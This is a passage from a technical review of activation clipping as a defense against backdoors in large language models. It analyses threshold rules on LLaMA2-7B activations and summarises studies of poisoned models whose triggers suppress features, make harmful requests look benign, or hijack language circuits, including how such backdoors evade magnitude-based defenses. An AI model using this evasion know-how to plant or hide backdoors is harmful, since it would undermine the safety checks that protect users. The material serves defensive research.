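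Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three language models on thirteen tasks and proposed four countermeasures, none of which clips activations. One countermeasure generates the first output token twice and compares the results, because errors at that stage were especially harmful.

### Flipped bits and triggers

The fault experiments show that some models can run with limits on their activations, but not that a trigger would exceed those limits. A cap of one million would be above every natural activation that Chen, Tian and colleagues measured in their 24 models and would still catch a bit flip that produces 1.7 × 10³⁸. A trigger-driven spike can be far smaller than that, as the chessboard trigger showed in image classifiers.

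In a narrow number format such as float16, a flipped bit can produce a value within the natural range of activations. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768. The largest natural activation in Qwen3-32B is 35,328, so a single cap set at that maximum would not clip the error.

Fault protection can also rely on faults being calculation errors. Repeating the calculation usually removes the error, and a checksum can reveal an incorrect multiplication. But a backdoored model calculates correctly with weights that an attacker has altered, so generating the first token twice would produce the attacker's token both times, and RangeGuard would record the range of a trigger-driven spike as correct.

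As a backdoor defense, FT2 has a similar weakness. It sets its limits from the prompt, which is where the trigger normally appears, so a trigger-driven spike would raise the limit meant to stop it. A defender would have to set the limits from separate clean text, which would require the calibration that FT2 avoids.

Hardware faults can create backdoors. Liu and Chen cite ONEFLIP, an attack that plants one by flipping a single bit in a model's stored weights. A range limit might catch the backdoor if the altered weight produced enormous activations, but an attacker who can choose the bit has an incentive to pick one that doesn't.

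## What different clipping thresholds would do to a language model

The usual rules for setting clipping bounds come from small classifiers, and nobody appears to have compared them on a large text generator. The comparison below applies five rules to the activation magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues published for LLaMA2-7B, without running a new experiment. For each rule, it calculates which clean values would change and how large a value a trigger could still produce. It can't show how much worse the model's text would become.

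The largest activations in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 in one dimension and −1,507 in another. At most tokens, both dimensions have ordinary values. The estimates for ordinary values assume a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, which is close to what Sun, Chen and colleagues measured at typical positions. Real activations include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the small numbers in the table are rough.

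The table shows the largest positive value that each rule would let through.

| Rule | Positive spiked dimension, first token | Positive spiked dimension, ordinary token | Ordinary dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of the whole layer | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Clean maximum of each dimension | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2.3 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations, by dimension | 122 | 122 | 1.5 |
| The same, by dimension and token role | 2,980 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

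The fifth rule learns its bounds from clean text, so they can't be calculated from a formula in advance. The rules can be tested on a hypothetical trigger that produces a value of 50 in an ordinary dimension, or 1,000 in the positive spiked dimension. Both numbers are invented.

### One percentile for the whole layer

The simplest rule is to pool all the values in a layer and set the cap at a chosen percentile. A cap at the 99th percentile clips about 400 of the 40,000 values in a ten-token sentence. It reduces all four massive activations to 1.1, along with any outlier feature above that level.

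Raising the percentile hardly helps to preserve massive activations. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the four massive activations are among nearly 17 million values, so even a cap at the 99.9999th percentile would clip all of them. The same percentile also gives different caps for short and long texts, because the number of massive activations barely grows with length.

This rule would limit triggers tightly, since it cuts values of both 50 and 1,000 to 1.1, but it would probably do serious damage to the model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which held three massive dimensions at zero or at their median after every block. The share of attention going to the beginning-of-sequence token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. Attention went from being as concentrated as an even split among about 4 tokens to as spread out as an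 even split among about 47, and no other sink replaced the first. The paper found that sinks depend on these few dimensions in models built like Llama, but not in models with the older LayerNorm.

### The clean maximum of each dimension

A separate bound for each dimension, set at the largest value in the calibration data, leaves natural spikes unchanged. With 100 calibration texts, the bound would be about 2,900 in the positive spiked dimension but only a little above 2 in an ordinary dimension, where clipping would shrink a trigger-driven spike of 50 by more than 95%.

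The bound is weak in the spiked dimensions, where an ordinary token normally has a value of around 0.2 but could reach 2,900 without being clipped. A trigger-driven spike of 1,000 would pass through unchanged, and RMSNorm would then make the token's other values about 31 times smaller. An attacker might use this to hide the content of tokens that follow the trigger, or to create an extra attention sink.

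The spike itself might have little direct effect on the next block. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that learned RMSNorm gains are often tiny in dimensions with outliers, for example 0.006 when the average is about 1. The largest possible normalized value in a row of 4,096 numbers is 64, and that gain would shrink it to less than 0.4. They conclude that outliers mainly rescale the other values, so this rescaling would be the main danger of a spike in such a dimension.

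### Three standard deviations

Another common rule allows three standard deviations on either side of each dimension's mean. On a bell curve, this range covers 99.7% of values, but the values in a spiked dimension don't follow a bell curve. Suppose that a fraction *p* of tokens have the value *M* in that dimension and the others are near zero. The mean is *pM* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*M*², so the upper bound is

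$$b = M\left(p+3\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)$$

The rule cuts the spike when *b* < *M*, which means 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)) < 1 − *p*. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 9*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 0.1. The rule therefore cuts every spike that appears at fewer than one token in ten, whatever its size.

With *M* = 2,600 and one such token in 4,096, the upper bound is about 122. Clipping there cuts the natural spike by 95% but still lets an ordinary token reach more than 600 times the median magnitude. The lower bound is about −121, so the rule also permits large negative values in a dimension where clean text has none.

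Using more standard deviations doesn't solve the problem. A rule that uses *k* standard deviations cuts spikes whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*²). To avoid cutting a spike that occurs at one token in 4,096, a defender would need 64 standard deviations. The bound would then be *M* itself, which leaves a backdoor as much room as clipping at the clean maximum. Bounds based on the median would cut the spike even more, because the median gives rare values almost no weight. The bound also depends on the length of the calibration texts, and would be about 350 with texts of 512 tokens instead of 4,096.

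However, a 95% cut may do less harm than it seems. The same formula gives a bound of about −71 in the negative spiked dimension, so both spikes shrink by the same factor and keep their ratio. RMSNorm then restores them to about 54 and −31, close to their usual normalized values of 55 and −32. The row turns by about 12 degrees, compared with 66 degrees for a shared cap of 10. (The earlier example gave 44 degrees for that cap because it set every ordinary value to 0.2.) Attention sinks might well survive this cut. The late layers are a separate risk, because a block there normally cancels full-size spikes.

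Natural spikes are more common in some models, but the rule would usually still clip them. If 5% of tokens, including commas and words like "of", had a massive activation of the same size, the bound would be only 70% of *M*. The share is probably lower in long texts, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found that such tokens in Mixtral are mostly in the early part of a 4,096-token input.

Clipping would shrink outlier features less than massive activations. An outlier feature that is large at 6% of tokens would keep about 77% of its height, and one that is large at most tokens would hardly change, because its mean is large too. But a massive activation and an outlier feature can share a dimension. Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first token. The first-token spike would inflate that dimension's standard deviation and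 loosen the bound for all the other tokens.

The three-standard-deviation rule is much better suited to detection than to clipping. *BadActs* uses it to measure the share of a text's activations, across all layers and dimensions, that fall within the three-deviation range. Two spiked dimensions out of 4,096 would barely change that share.

### Separate bounds for special tokens

Because the natural spikes in LLaMA2-7B are nearly constant, a defender could set tighter bounds by choosing them separately for each combination of dimension and token role, such as first token, first period or line break, and everything else, instead of using the same bound for all tokens. At the first token, three standard deviations give a range of 2,557 ± 423 in the positive spiked dimension and −1,507 ± 249 in the negative one. At ordinary tokens, the bounds in both dimensions could be as tight as in any other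 dimension, so a trigger-driven spike of 1,000 would be clipped to about 1.5.

If every text starts with the beginning-of-sequence token, its range can be a single number, since no later text can change that token's row.

The first period is harder to protect than the first token. Its activations can depend on the words before it, including a trigger. It may also need a different range. In the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for a short sentence, the values at one of these two tokens are more than three times as large as at the other. An attacker who knew the rule could also put a period in the trigger, so that the rule would allow a spike there.

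In models like LLaMA2-70B and Mixtral, even identifying a token's role is difficult. Numerals have massive activations in some contexts and not in others, so a list of tokens isn't enough. A defender also can't safely identify spike tokens by a high value in the gating channel that Mao and colleagues found (dimension 310 in LLaMA2-7B), because a trigger that produced a spike by the same route would have a high value there too. The defender has to assign roles from something the trigger can't easily imitate, such as a fixed position.

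Misclassifying a token is harmful in either direction. If the defender overlooks a token with a natural spike, the rule cuts the spike to about 1.5. If the defender wrongly gives an ordinary token the first token's range, the lower limit raises its value from 0.2 to 2,134 and creates a massive activation. Dropping the lower limit prevents this, but the rule then allows a trigger-driven spike on every comma or "of" that might have a natural one.

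### Bounds learned from clean text

UNIT and *BadActs* learn bounds that preserve a classifier's performance on clean data. For a text generator, the defender could minimize the clipped model's loss in predicting the next token, or the difference between its predictions and the original model's. Even a small calibration set of 50 texts of 4,096 tokens provides about 200,000 predictions to check. Removing the massive activations ruins LLaMA2-7B's predictions, so the loss should keep the bounds from falling too far.

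The existing methods would need changes first. In the version of UNIT that Cheng and colleagues describe, each bound starts four standard deviations above the mean. If a neuron had the same pattern of spikes as the positive spiked dimension, its bound would start at about 163, so UNIT would cut the spike before any optimization. UNIT then takes about 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Its optimizer, Adam, usually moves a bound by about the learning rate at each step, or 0.05 in total, which is far too little to raise the bound from 163 to 2,600.

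*BadActs* starts with wide intervals, which is safer, but its penalty is poorly suited to spiked dimensions. In each layer, it penalizes the square root of the sum of the squared interval widths. If one interval is 2,600 wide and an ordinary one is 2 wide, the penalty's gradient is 1,300 times larger for the wide one. The method would therefore narrow the intervals around natural spikes first and barely tighten those of ordinary dimensions, where tight bounds would be most useful. A defender could correct both problems by measuring each bound relative to its dimension's clean range.

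A clipping bound learned separately for each dimension would still apply to every token. If the model needed a first-token spike of at least 500 to work properly, the bound for that dimension would have to be at least 500, so any other token could also reach 500 there without being clipped.

The defender also needs a replacement for label accuracy. Perplexity, the obvious choice, can hide rare, serious errors because it is an average. If clipping made the correct token a thousand times less likely at one position in a thousand, perplexity would rise by only about 0.7%. That position might be a digit in a calculation or the word "not". A sensible limit would therefore cover the worst-affected tokens as well as the average, and the defender would also have to check text that the clipped model generates.

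*The Assistant Axis* (2026), an example of broader testing, limits how far a chat model's hidden state can move along a direction linked to its normal assistant persona. The researchers compared layers and limits by measuring the rate of harmful responses and average performance on four tests, including instruction following and school math. Performance fell more when they instead limited movement along the main axis of variation among the model's possible roles.

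Tests like these protect only the abilities they cover. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose interventions that kept losses small on a set of capability tests, and found that these interventions could still damage other abilities and didn't always carry over cleanly to open-ended writing. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the limits from *The Assistant Axis* don't transfer to other languages when calibrated on English. Bounds learned from English web pages could fail in the same way on Korean text or computer code.

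Clipping only suspicious texts would reduce the damage. By default, *BadActs* clips the texts that its detector flags, which include about 20% of clean ones. Averaged over four datasets and four attacks, clean accuracy was 93.1% with the detector and 90.7% when the method clipped every text. The attack success rate was only slightly higher with the detector, at 23.9% compared with 22.3%. But if clipping made a text generator write nonsense, it would still do so for about one in five clean requests.

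### Negative spikes and where to clip

An upper bound alone can do more harm than a two-sided one. In LLaMA2-7B, a two-sided cap of 100 rotates the first token's row by about 19 degrees. An upper bound alone of 100 rotates it by about 56 degrees, because it removes most of the positive spike and leaves the negative one at full size. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest activations are both negative, so an upper bound would leave them intact, but it would also miss any negative spike from a trigger. Because each natural spike always has the same sign, a defender can set a loose bound on the side where it occurs and a tight one on the other.

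Clipping can also stop spikes before they form. Mao and colleagues trace the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to neurons 10411 and 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward block. Both neurons contribute to the two spiked dimensions in nearly the same ratio. Capping them should therefore shrink both spikes by about the same factor, and RMSNorm would undo much of that change. A shared cap on the hidden state would instead make the two spikes equal.

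Such a cap can still be too low. Oh and colleagues found that silencing as few as three of the most important early neurons noticeably reduced the performance of Llama models. Mixtral has eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, and in the layer where the spikes arise, it sends the beginning-of-sequence token almost entirely to one of them. A defender might only need to cap neurons in that block.

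A cap on the early neurons alone wouldn't affect a spike that a trigger produced in a later layer, but extending the cap to all neurons would be riskier. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed large positive gate values in trained models that use the same kind of feed-forward block as Llama, and found the models sensitive to the change.

### Replacing spikes with stored values

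The defender could also overwrite natural spikes with stored means, which did almost no harm in the LLaMA2 experiments. The defender must compute these means only from tokens with massive activations. Across all tokens in a 4,096-token text, the positive spiked dimension has a mean of only about 0.6 and a median near zero, so overwriting a spike with either value would remove it.

Replacement works best when combined with tight bounds at all other tokens. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, so this combination would protect them and leave almost no room for large values elsewhere. In theory, it is the most promising of these schemes for such a model. The performance lost by clipping unusual but harmless values at ordinary tokens still has to be measured.

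### What better calibration can't fix

Most of the problems above come from crude calibration. A percentile for the whole layer groups together different dimensions, and the three-sigma rule groups together tokens that need different bounds. A defender can correct these mistakes, add the missing negative bounds, and calibrate on data in more than one language while still limiting magnitudes.

Even perfectly calibrated thresholds would miss some backdoors. If a trigger produces a spike of the usual size in the usual dimension, at a token that could plausibly have one, the spike's magnitude is not evidence of an attack, and only the context could reveal it.

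A trigger can also change a row greatly without producing any large values. Suppose it flips the signs of half the values in an ordinary row whose entries are all about the same size. This turns the row by about 90 degrees but leaves every magnitude the same. If clean values in each dimension are spread evenly around zero, none of the five rules would clip anything.

Limits on direction can catch some of these changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) writes such a cap as

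$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}-\max(0,\;\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}-\tau)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is a token's row, **v** is a unit vector, and τ is the largest component the row may have along **v**. If **v** points along a single dimension, this is the ordinary one-sided clip. Lowering τ strengthens the effect but changes more of the model's activations. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also doesn't know which **v** to use.

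Natural spikes complicate this method as well. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 along each dimension. The two spikes at LLaMA2-7B's first token would give that token a projection of around 46, positive or negative, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary token. In the reward-hacking study, the caps apply only to the reasoning tokens that the model generates, so they don't affect the first token. A backdoor defense that also covered the prompt would need separate limits for tokens with natural spikes.

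## Studies of backdoored language models

Clipping can stop a language model's backdoor only if the trigger produces unusually large activations. Many triggers do this in image classifiers, but 2025 and 2026 studies of backdoored language models also describe triggers that switch features off or make a harmful prompt's hidden state resemble that of a harmless one. Capping large values reverses neither change.

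### The trigger and the poisoned weights

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues trained backdoors into the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the datasets AG News (news stories to sort into four topics), SST-2 (the movie reviews from the classifier experiments) and LLM-LAT (safety-related requests). The triggers were a rare word, a natural phrase and a writing style.

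For each trigger, the team poisoned the training data in two ways. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples from another class and changes their labels to the target class. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples already in the target class, so every label stays correct. This gives six attack settings for each model and dataset, or 54 in all.

To separate the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoned weights, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger. Let *g* be the logit of the attacker's target label minus that of the original label. The total shift toward the target splits into three parts:

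$$g_{\text{PT}}-g_{\text{CC}}=(g_{\text{CT}}-g_{\text{CC}})+(g_{\text{PC}}-g_{\text{CC}})+I$$

The first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the prompt (clean or triggered). The first bracket is the trigger's effect on a clean model, the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on a clean prompt, and *I* is the extra shift when both are present.

When Gemma sorted news stories, a dirty-label attack with a phrase trigger shifted *g* by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, which leaves 18.2 for the interaction between the two. In the other two dirty-label attacks on this model and task, the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift.

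These backdoors therefore push the output strongly toward the target label, much as backdoors do in image classifiers. But *g* measures only the output, and many small changes in the hidden state can add up to a large shift in *g* without a large change in any one dimension.

### Four kinds of feature

To trace the shift inside the model, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large learned set, which had 131,000 features in the main Gemma analysis. For a token's row **x**, it computes

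$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

where **b** is a learned offset and σ is a function that keeps most features at zero. Each entry of **z** is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature moves the row. These features are learned directions, unlike the feature dimensions in earlier sections, which are columns of the hidden state.

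A feature contributes to *g* in proportion to its strength and to how much its direction favors the target label over the original one. For each attack, the team selected about 60 features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on clean prompts and the poisoned model on triggered prompts. They sorted them into four types by mean strength in the four conditions. The table shows one example of each type from Gemma on AG News.

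| Feature type | Clean model, clean prompt | Clean model, triggered prompt | Poisoned model, clean prompt | Poisoned model, triggered prompt | Contribution to *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The interaction feature fits the premise of clipping well because it is weak until the poisoned model reads a triggered prompt. Capping its strength at 1 would remove more than 90% of the resulting spike.

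An upper bound can't restore the feature that the trigger switches off. This feature presumably supports the original label, and losing it contributes more to the shift than any of the other three examples does. A lower bound could force it back on, but most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so keeping this one active everywhere would add evidence for its topic to stories about something else.

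Clipping the mixed feature would interfere with ordinary use. Its mean strength on clean prompts is about 28, so a cap near that level would also reduce it on some clean prompts. A higher cap would avoid this but leave more of the trigger's effect in place. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers, where some neurons carried both the backdoor and ordinary features.

The poisoned weights more than triple the strength of the weight-modified feature on clean prompts, and the trigger hardly changes it further. A defender who sets clipping bounds by running clean text through the poisoned model would therefore treat the raised level as normal.

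### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

The two kinds of poisoning produced different mixtures of features. The table shows the totals over all three models, three datasets and three triggers.

| Feature type | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

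Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings. In Gemma on AG News, for example, 27 to 35 of the 60 selected features were interaction features in dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. A cap on feature strength should therefore work better against dirty-label attacks. Even in those attacks, more than half of the selected features were of types that are difficult or impossible to correct with a cap.

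The exact percentages deserve little weight. Zeng and colleagues count a feature as an interaction feature if its strength in the poisoned model on triggered prompts is more than twice its strength in every other condition, after adding a small constant to the others. They tried other values for the factor of two and for the constant. Raising either makes the test harder to pass, so the share of interaction features in a fixed set can only stay the same or fall. But for dirty-label attacks on Llama, the reported share rises from 37.8% at the loosest settings to 98.7% at the strictest. The published rule can't produce that result, so either the analysis differed from its description or the table contains an error.

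Dirty-label attacks had a larger share of interaction features than clean-label attacks at every setting the team reported. Whatever the totals are, a single example of a suppressed feature is enough to show that a trigger can act by removing something.

### Feature strength and activation size

A feature adds its direction, multiplied by its strength, to the hidden state, so a strength of 14.1 doesn't mean that the hidden state contains a value of 14.1. If a direction of length 1 is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each entry has a magnitude of 1/64, and a strength of 14.1 would change each dimension by about 0.22. That is about the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B, so a cap on individual values would be unlikely to catch it.

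If the direction were instead concentrated in one dimension, that dimension would change by nearly 14. Zeng and colleagues report feature strengths but not the resulting hidden-state values, so their examples are compatible with either case. To use the interaction features, a defender would probably have to clip in the sparse autoencoder's feature space, which requires a suitable autoencoder for the model. Few are publicly available for chat models.

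### Replacing suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether changing the features disables the backdoor. For this they selected features without using the trigger or the target label. They compared each feature's mean strength μ on the inputs they wanted to protect with its mean on a small set of clean calibration data, and scored the difference as

$$s_i=\frac{\left|\mu_i^{\text{protected}}-\mu_i^{\text{clean}}\right|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}+\epsilon}$$

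where σ is the standard deviation on the clean data and ε is a small constant. The score uses the absolute difference, so it finds suppressed features as well as ones that rise. But it depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger. If only 1% did, the mean strength of the interaction feature above would rise from 0.4 to about 0.54, which the score could easily miss.

The team then replaced the strength of each high-scoring feature with a value from a reference model. They call this clamping, but it isn't a cap. A simplified, equivalent form of their formula is

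$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\sum_{i\in S}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\right)\mathbf{w}_i$$

where *S* is the set of selected features and **w**_i is the direction of feature *i*. The replacement works both ways, lowering interaction features and switching suppressed ones back on. It can also change a feature whose strength is well within its normal range.

The method doesn't change the rest of the row, including any massive activation that the selected features don't represent. Clipping the hidden state would shrink that activation. Zeng and colleagues don't specify which token positions they clamp or whether they treat the beginning-of-sequence token differently, so the method's effect on attention sinks is unclear.

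The experiments used two reference models, the public base model and a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for several of the harder cases and one easier one, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Model and dataset | Attack | Before | Base model as reference | Clean fine-tuned model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AG News | Dirty-label, rare word | 100.0 (92.7) | 9.7 (90.4) | 4.5 (92.4) |
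| Llama, SST-2 | Clean-label, rare word | 100.0 (95.9) | 15.2 (92.5) | 11.9 (96.2) |
| Qwen, AG News | Clean-label, style | 92.2 (91.5) | 2.3 (88.9) | 1.8 (92.1) |
| Llama, LLM-LAT | Dirty-label, style | 90.2 (99.7) | 23.7 (99.8) | 7.8 (100.0) |
| Gemma, LLM-LAT | Clean-label, style | 100.0 (99.7) | 28.2 (99.8) | 15.4 (100.0) |

The 28.2% for Gemma is the weakest result with the base model as the reference. With the clean fine-tuned model as the reference, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. The selected features therefore account for much of the backdoor in these tests, and changing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

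A real defender would probably get somewhat worse results than Zeng and colleagues. For each method, they report the lowest attack success rate they reached with minimal loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success to find the best setting. Both versions also need a trusted reference model. The public base model is often available, but a clean model fine-tuned on the same task usually isn't.

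The paper describes its evaluation as focused on controlled, classification-style settings and leaves open-ended generation to future work. It measures the damage by clean accuracy, which can hide a good deal of harm to text generation.

The same paper compares clamping with four existing defenses. On Llama, BEEAR and CROW reduced the average success of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. With RepGuard, the averages were 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. The authors attribute these differences to the different kinds of feature behind the two types of attack. They argue that a defense built on one fixed assumption is unlikely to stop both, and present clamping as a method that can. But the comparison lists identical undefended success rates for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which is very unlikely for 18 attacks on three separately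 trained models. The undefended rates for Llama also differ from those in the clamping experiments. At least some of the undefended figures must be wrong, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the clamping results.

### Harmful prompts that look harmless

Backdoors in chat models are often designed to make the model comply with harmful requests rather than choose a particular label. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of backdoored chat models on benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger.

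At layer 1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts had similar hidden states with and without the trigger, and both were far from those of benign prompts. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved away from the other harmful prompts and toward the benign ones. At layer 31, they had a higher cosine similarity to benign prompts than to untriggered harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were benign.

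This is nearly the opposite of what a clipping defense targets. If a defender learns the bounds from benign text, a hidden state that has come to resemble benign text will probably lie within them. However, cosine similarity compares directions, so it doesn't rule out a few unusually large values, particularly in the early layers where the trigger begins to take effect.

Li and colleagues also tested the triggers at different positions in the prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of 50 harmful requests at the start of the prompt, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. They describe the effect of position as minimal, but another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end. Fragments of triggers also succeeded, including "agic" on 52% of requests. They don't compare these results with a success rate for the same prompts without any trigger, so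 they can't rule out that fine-tuning on harmful requests weakened the models' refusals in general. If the fragments do act as triggers, a defender who sets tight bounds for particular tokens or positions can't assume that the backdoor depends on those tokens or positions.

### Neurons that rise or change sign

The same researchers looked for individual neurons that respond to a trigger. They call a neuron critical if its mean output passes one of two tests:

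$$a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{normal}}>\eta\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{normal}}}{a_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda\qquad\text{(both means positive)}$$

$$\left|a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{normal}}\right|>\eta\qquad\text{(means of opposite sign)}$$

Here *a*_trig is the mean on triggered harmful prompts, and *a*_normal is the average of the means on benign and untriggered harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. The tests apply to the outputs of all three matrices in the feed-forward block, except that the sign-change test doesn't apply to the gate.

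These changes are much smaller than the spikes in image classifiers. A neuron whose mean rises from 4 to 5.1 passes the first test, even if individual clean prompts often push it above 5.1. A cap at the clean maximum would then not remove the change. A neuron that goes from −0.6 to 0.6 passes the second test, although its magnitude hasn't changed. Neither test detects a neuron whose positive output falls to nearly zero, so the method would miss the neuron equivalent of a suppressed feature.

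To find these neurons, a defender needs triggered prompts, just as the developers of UNIT needed triggered images to measure spikes in image classifiers. Li and colleagues search for substitute triggers instead. Starting from three exclamation marks, they repeatedly swap in tokens that make the model's output on harmful prompts more like its output on benign ones. The strings they found were mostly gibberish, but on average they worked almost as well as the original triggers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the originals.

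The researchers used these substitutes to find the critical neurons, about 0.1% of the total, and multiplied those neurons' weights by a small factor. The original triggers' average success rate across five models and four kinds of attack fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the most resistant of the five, with 10.5% of attacks still succeeding. In a separate test on Llama-2-70B-Chat, the average success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

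These are some of the better results for models that write free text, but they come from damping, which shrinks a neuron's output on every prompt, while clipping changes only the values above a bound. For the neuron that rises from 4 to 5.1, damping by a factor of 0.1 would leave about 0.5. Even a cap at the neuron's normal mean would leave 4, which might still be enough for the backdoor to work.

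When Li and colleagues varied the damping factor, very small values, which suppress these neurons most strongly, sharply reduced the model's performance on all three tests, while more attacks succeeded at values above 0.1. They therefore recommend 0.1, but their list of settings gives 0.01, so it isn't clear which factor produced the main results. Either way, some of the neurons that carry the backdoor also seem to contribute to ordinary answers.

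In one comparison of defenses, quantization to 4-bit integers only reduced average attack success from 65.2% to 52.3%, and it slightly raised the rate in Qwen3-8B. Quantization therefore can't replace a dedicated defense, even though some quantization methods clip extreme values.

### Triggers that use ordinary language circuits

A trigger may also work through parts of the model that have an ordinary purpose. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers included harmless backdoors in the original training data, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French or German.

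The team located the attention heads involved by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct French or German continuation. The fake triggers were Latin, like the real ones, and had the same number of tokens, so differences in length couldn't explain the result. In a second experiment, the team replaced the trigger with French or German text and used the same method to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

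They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment. The Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the model and language, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would have an index below 0.01. The head with the strongest overlap also tended to produce similar outputs in both cases, with cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80.

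A cap on these heads would face the same difficulty as a cap on mixed features. If the trigger makes the heads produce roughly what they produce for ordinary French text, a cap that stops the backdoor may also stop the model from writing French. If the defender calibrates the cap only on English text, the clipped model could appear to work but fail when a user writes in another language.

Lasnier and colleagues argue that defenses based on abnormal activations miss backdoors of this kind. Their experiments support this for the heads they found, but patching measures how much a component affects the output, not how large its activations are. The model also has to recognize the Latin words before it can use the language heads. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and large activations could play some part there. These models could already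 switch languages, so a backdoor for an entirely new behavior might rely less on existing components.

### Attention heads that behave alike

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer anomaly. The researchers recorded how each attention head in backdoored LLaMA2-7B models distributed attention from the generated tokens over the prompt, then computed the cosine similarity between different heads' patterns. The table shows the 99th percentile of these similarities.

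| Attack | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (inserted word) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (trigger split across the prompt) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Many attention heads concentrate on the trigger instead of collecting different information from the prompt. The proposed explanation is that the trigger is the simplest cue for the attacker's output. This happens even when the trigger is a sentence structure, which a defense that looks for attention on one particular word would have trouble detecting.

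This anomaly is in the similarity between heads, which a magnitude limit doesn't measure. Attention weights always lie between zero and one, so a cap at the clean maximum would rarely affect them. Large activations could still cause the pattern. In an ordinary model, a token with massive activations attracts attention from many heads, and a trigger token might do the same. But heads also become more alike if they all attend more to the first token, and the similarity scores don't distinguish between these possibilities. A trigger can also fall on a position that is already an attention sink, where large activations are normal.

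Jin and colleagues repair a model by first identifying suspicious heads, which have unusually similar attention patterns and a strong influence on the output. They train these heads to match the average pattern of the safe heads, then fine-tune the model on a few clean examples, using a lower learning rate for the suspicious heads. On a backdoor that makes Mistral-7B refuse ordinary requests, the repair lowered attack success from 99.0% to 8.5% and clean accuracy from 97.0% to 94.1%. A backdoor that uses the same trigger method but changes the sentiment of the model's answers was harder to remove, and its success rate fell from 95.8% to 25.7%.

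Jin and colleagues suggest that sentiment backdoors are harder because the trigger influences word choice throughout the answer without causing such concentrated attention. If they are right, these backdoors would also be hard to clip, since their effect may consist of many small changes.

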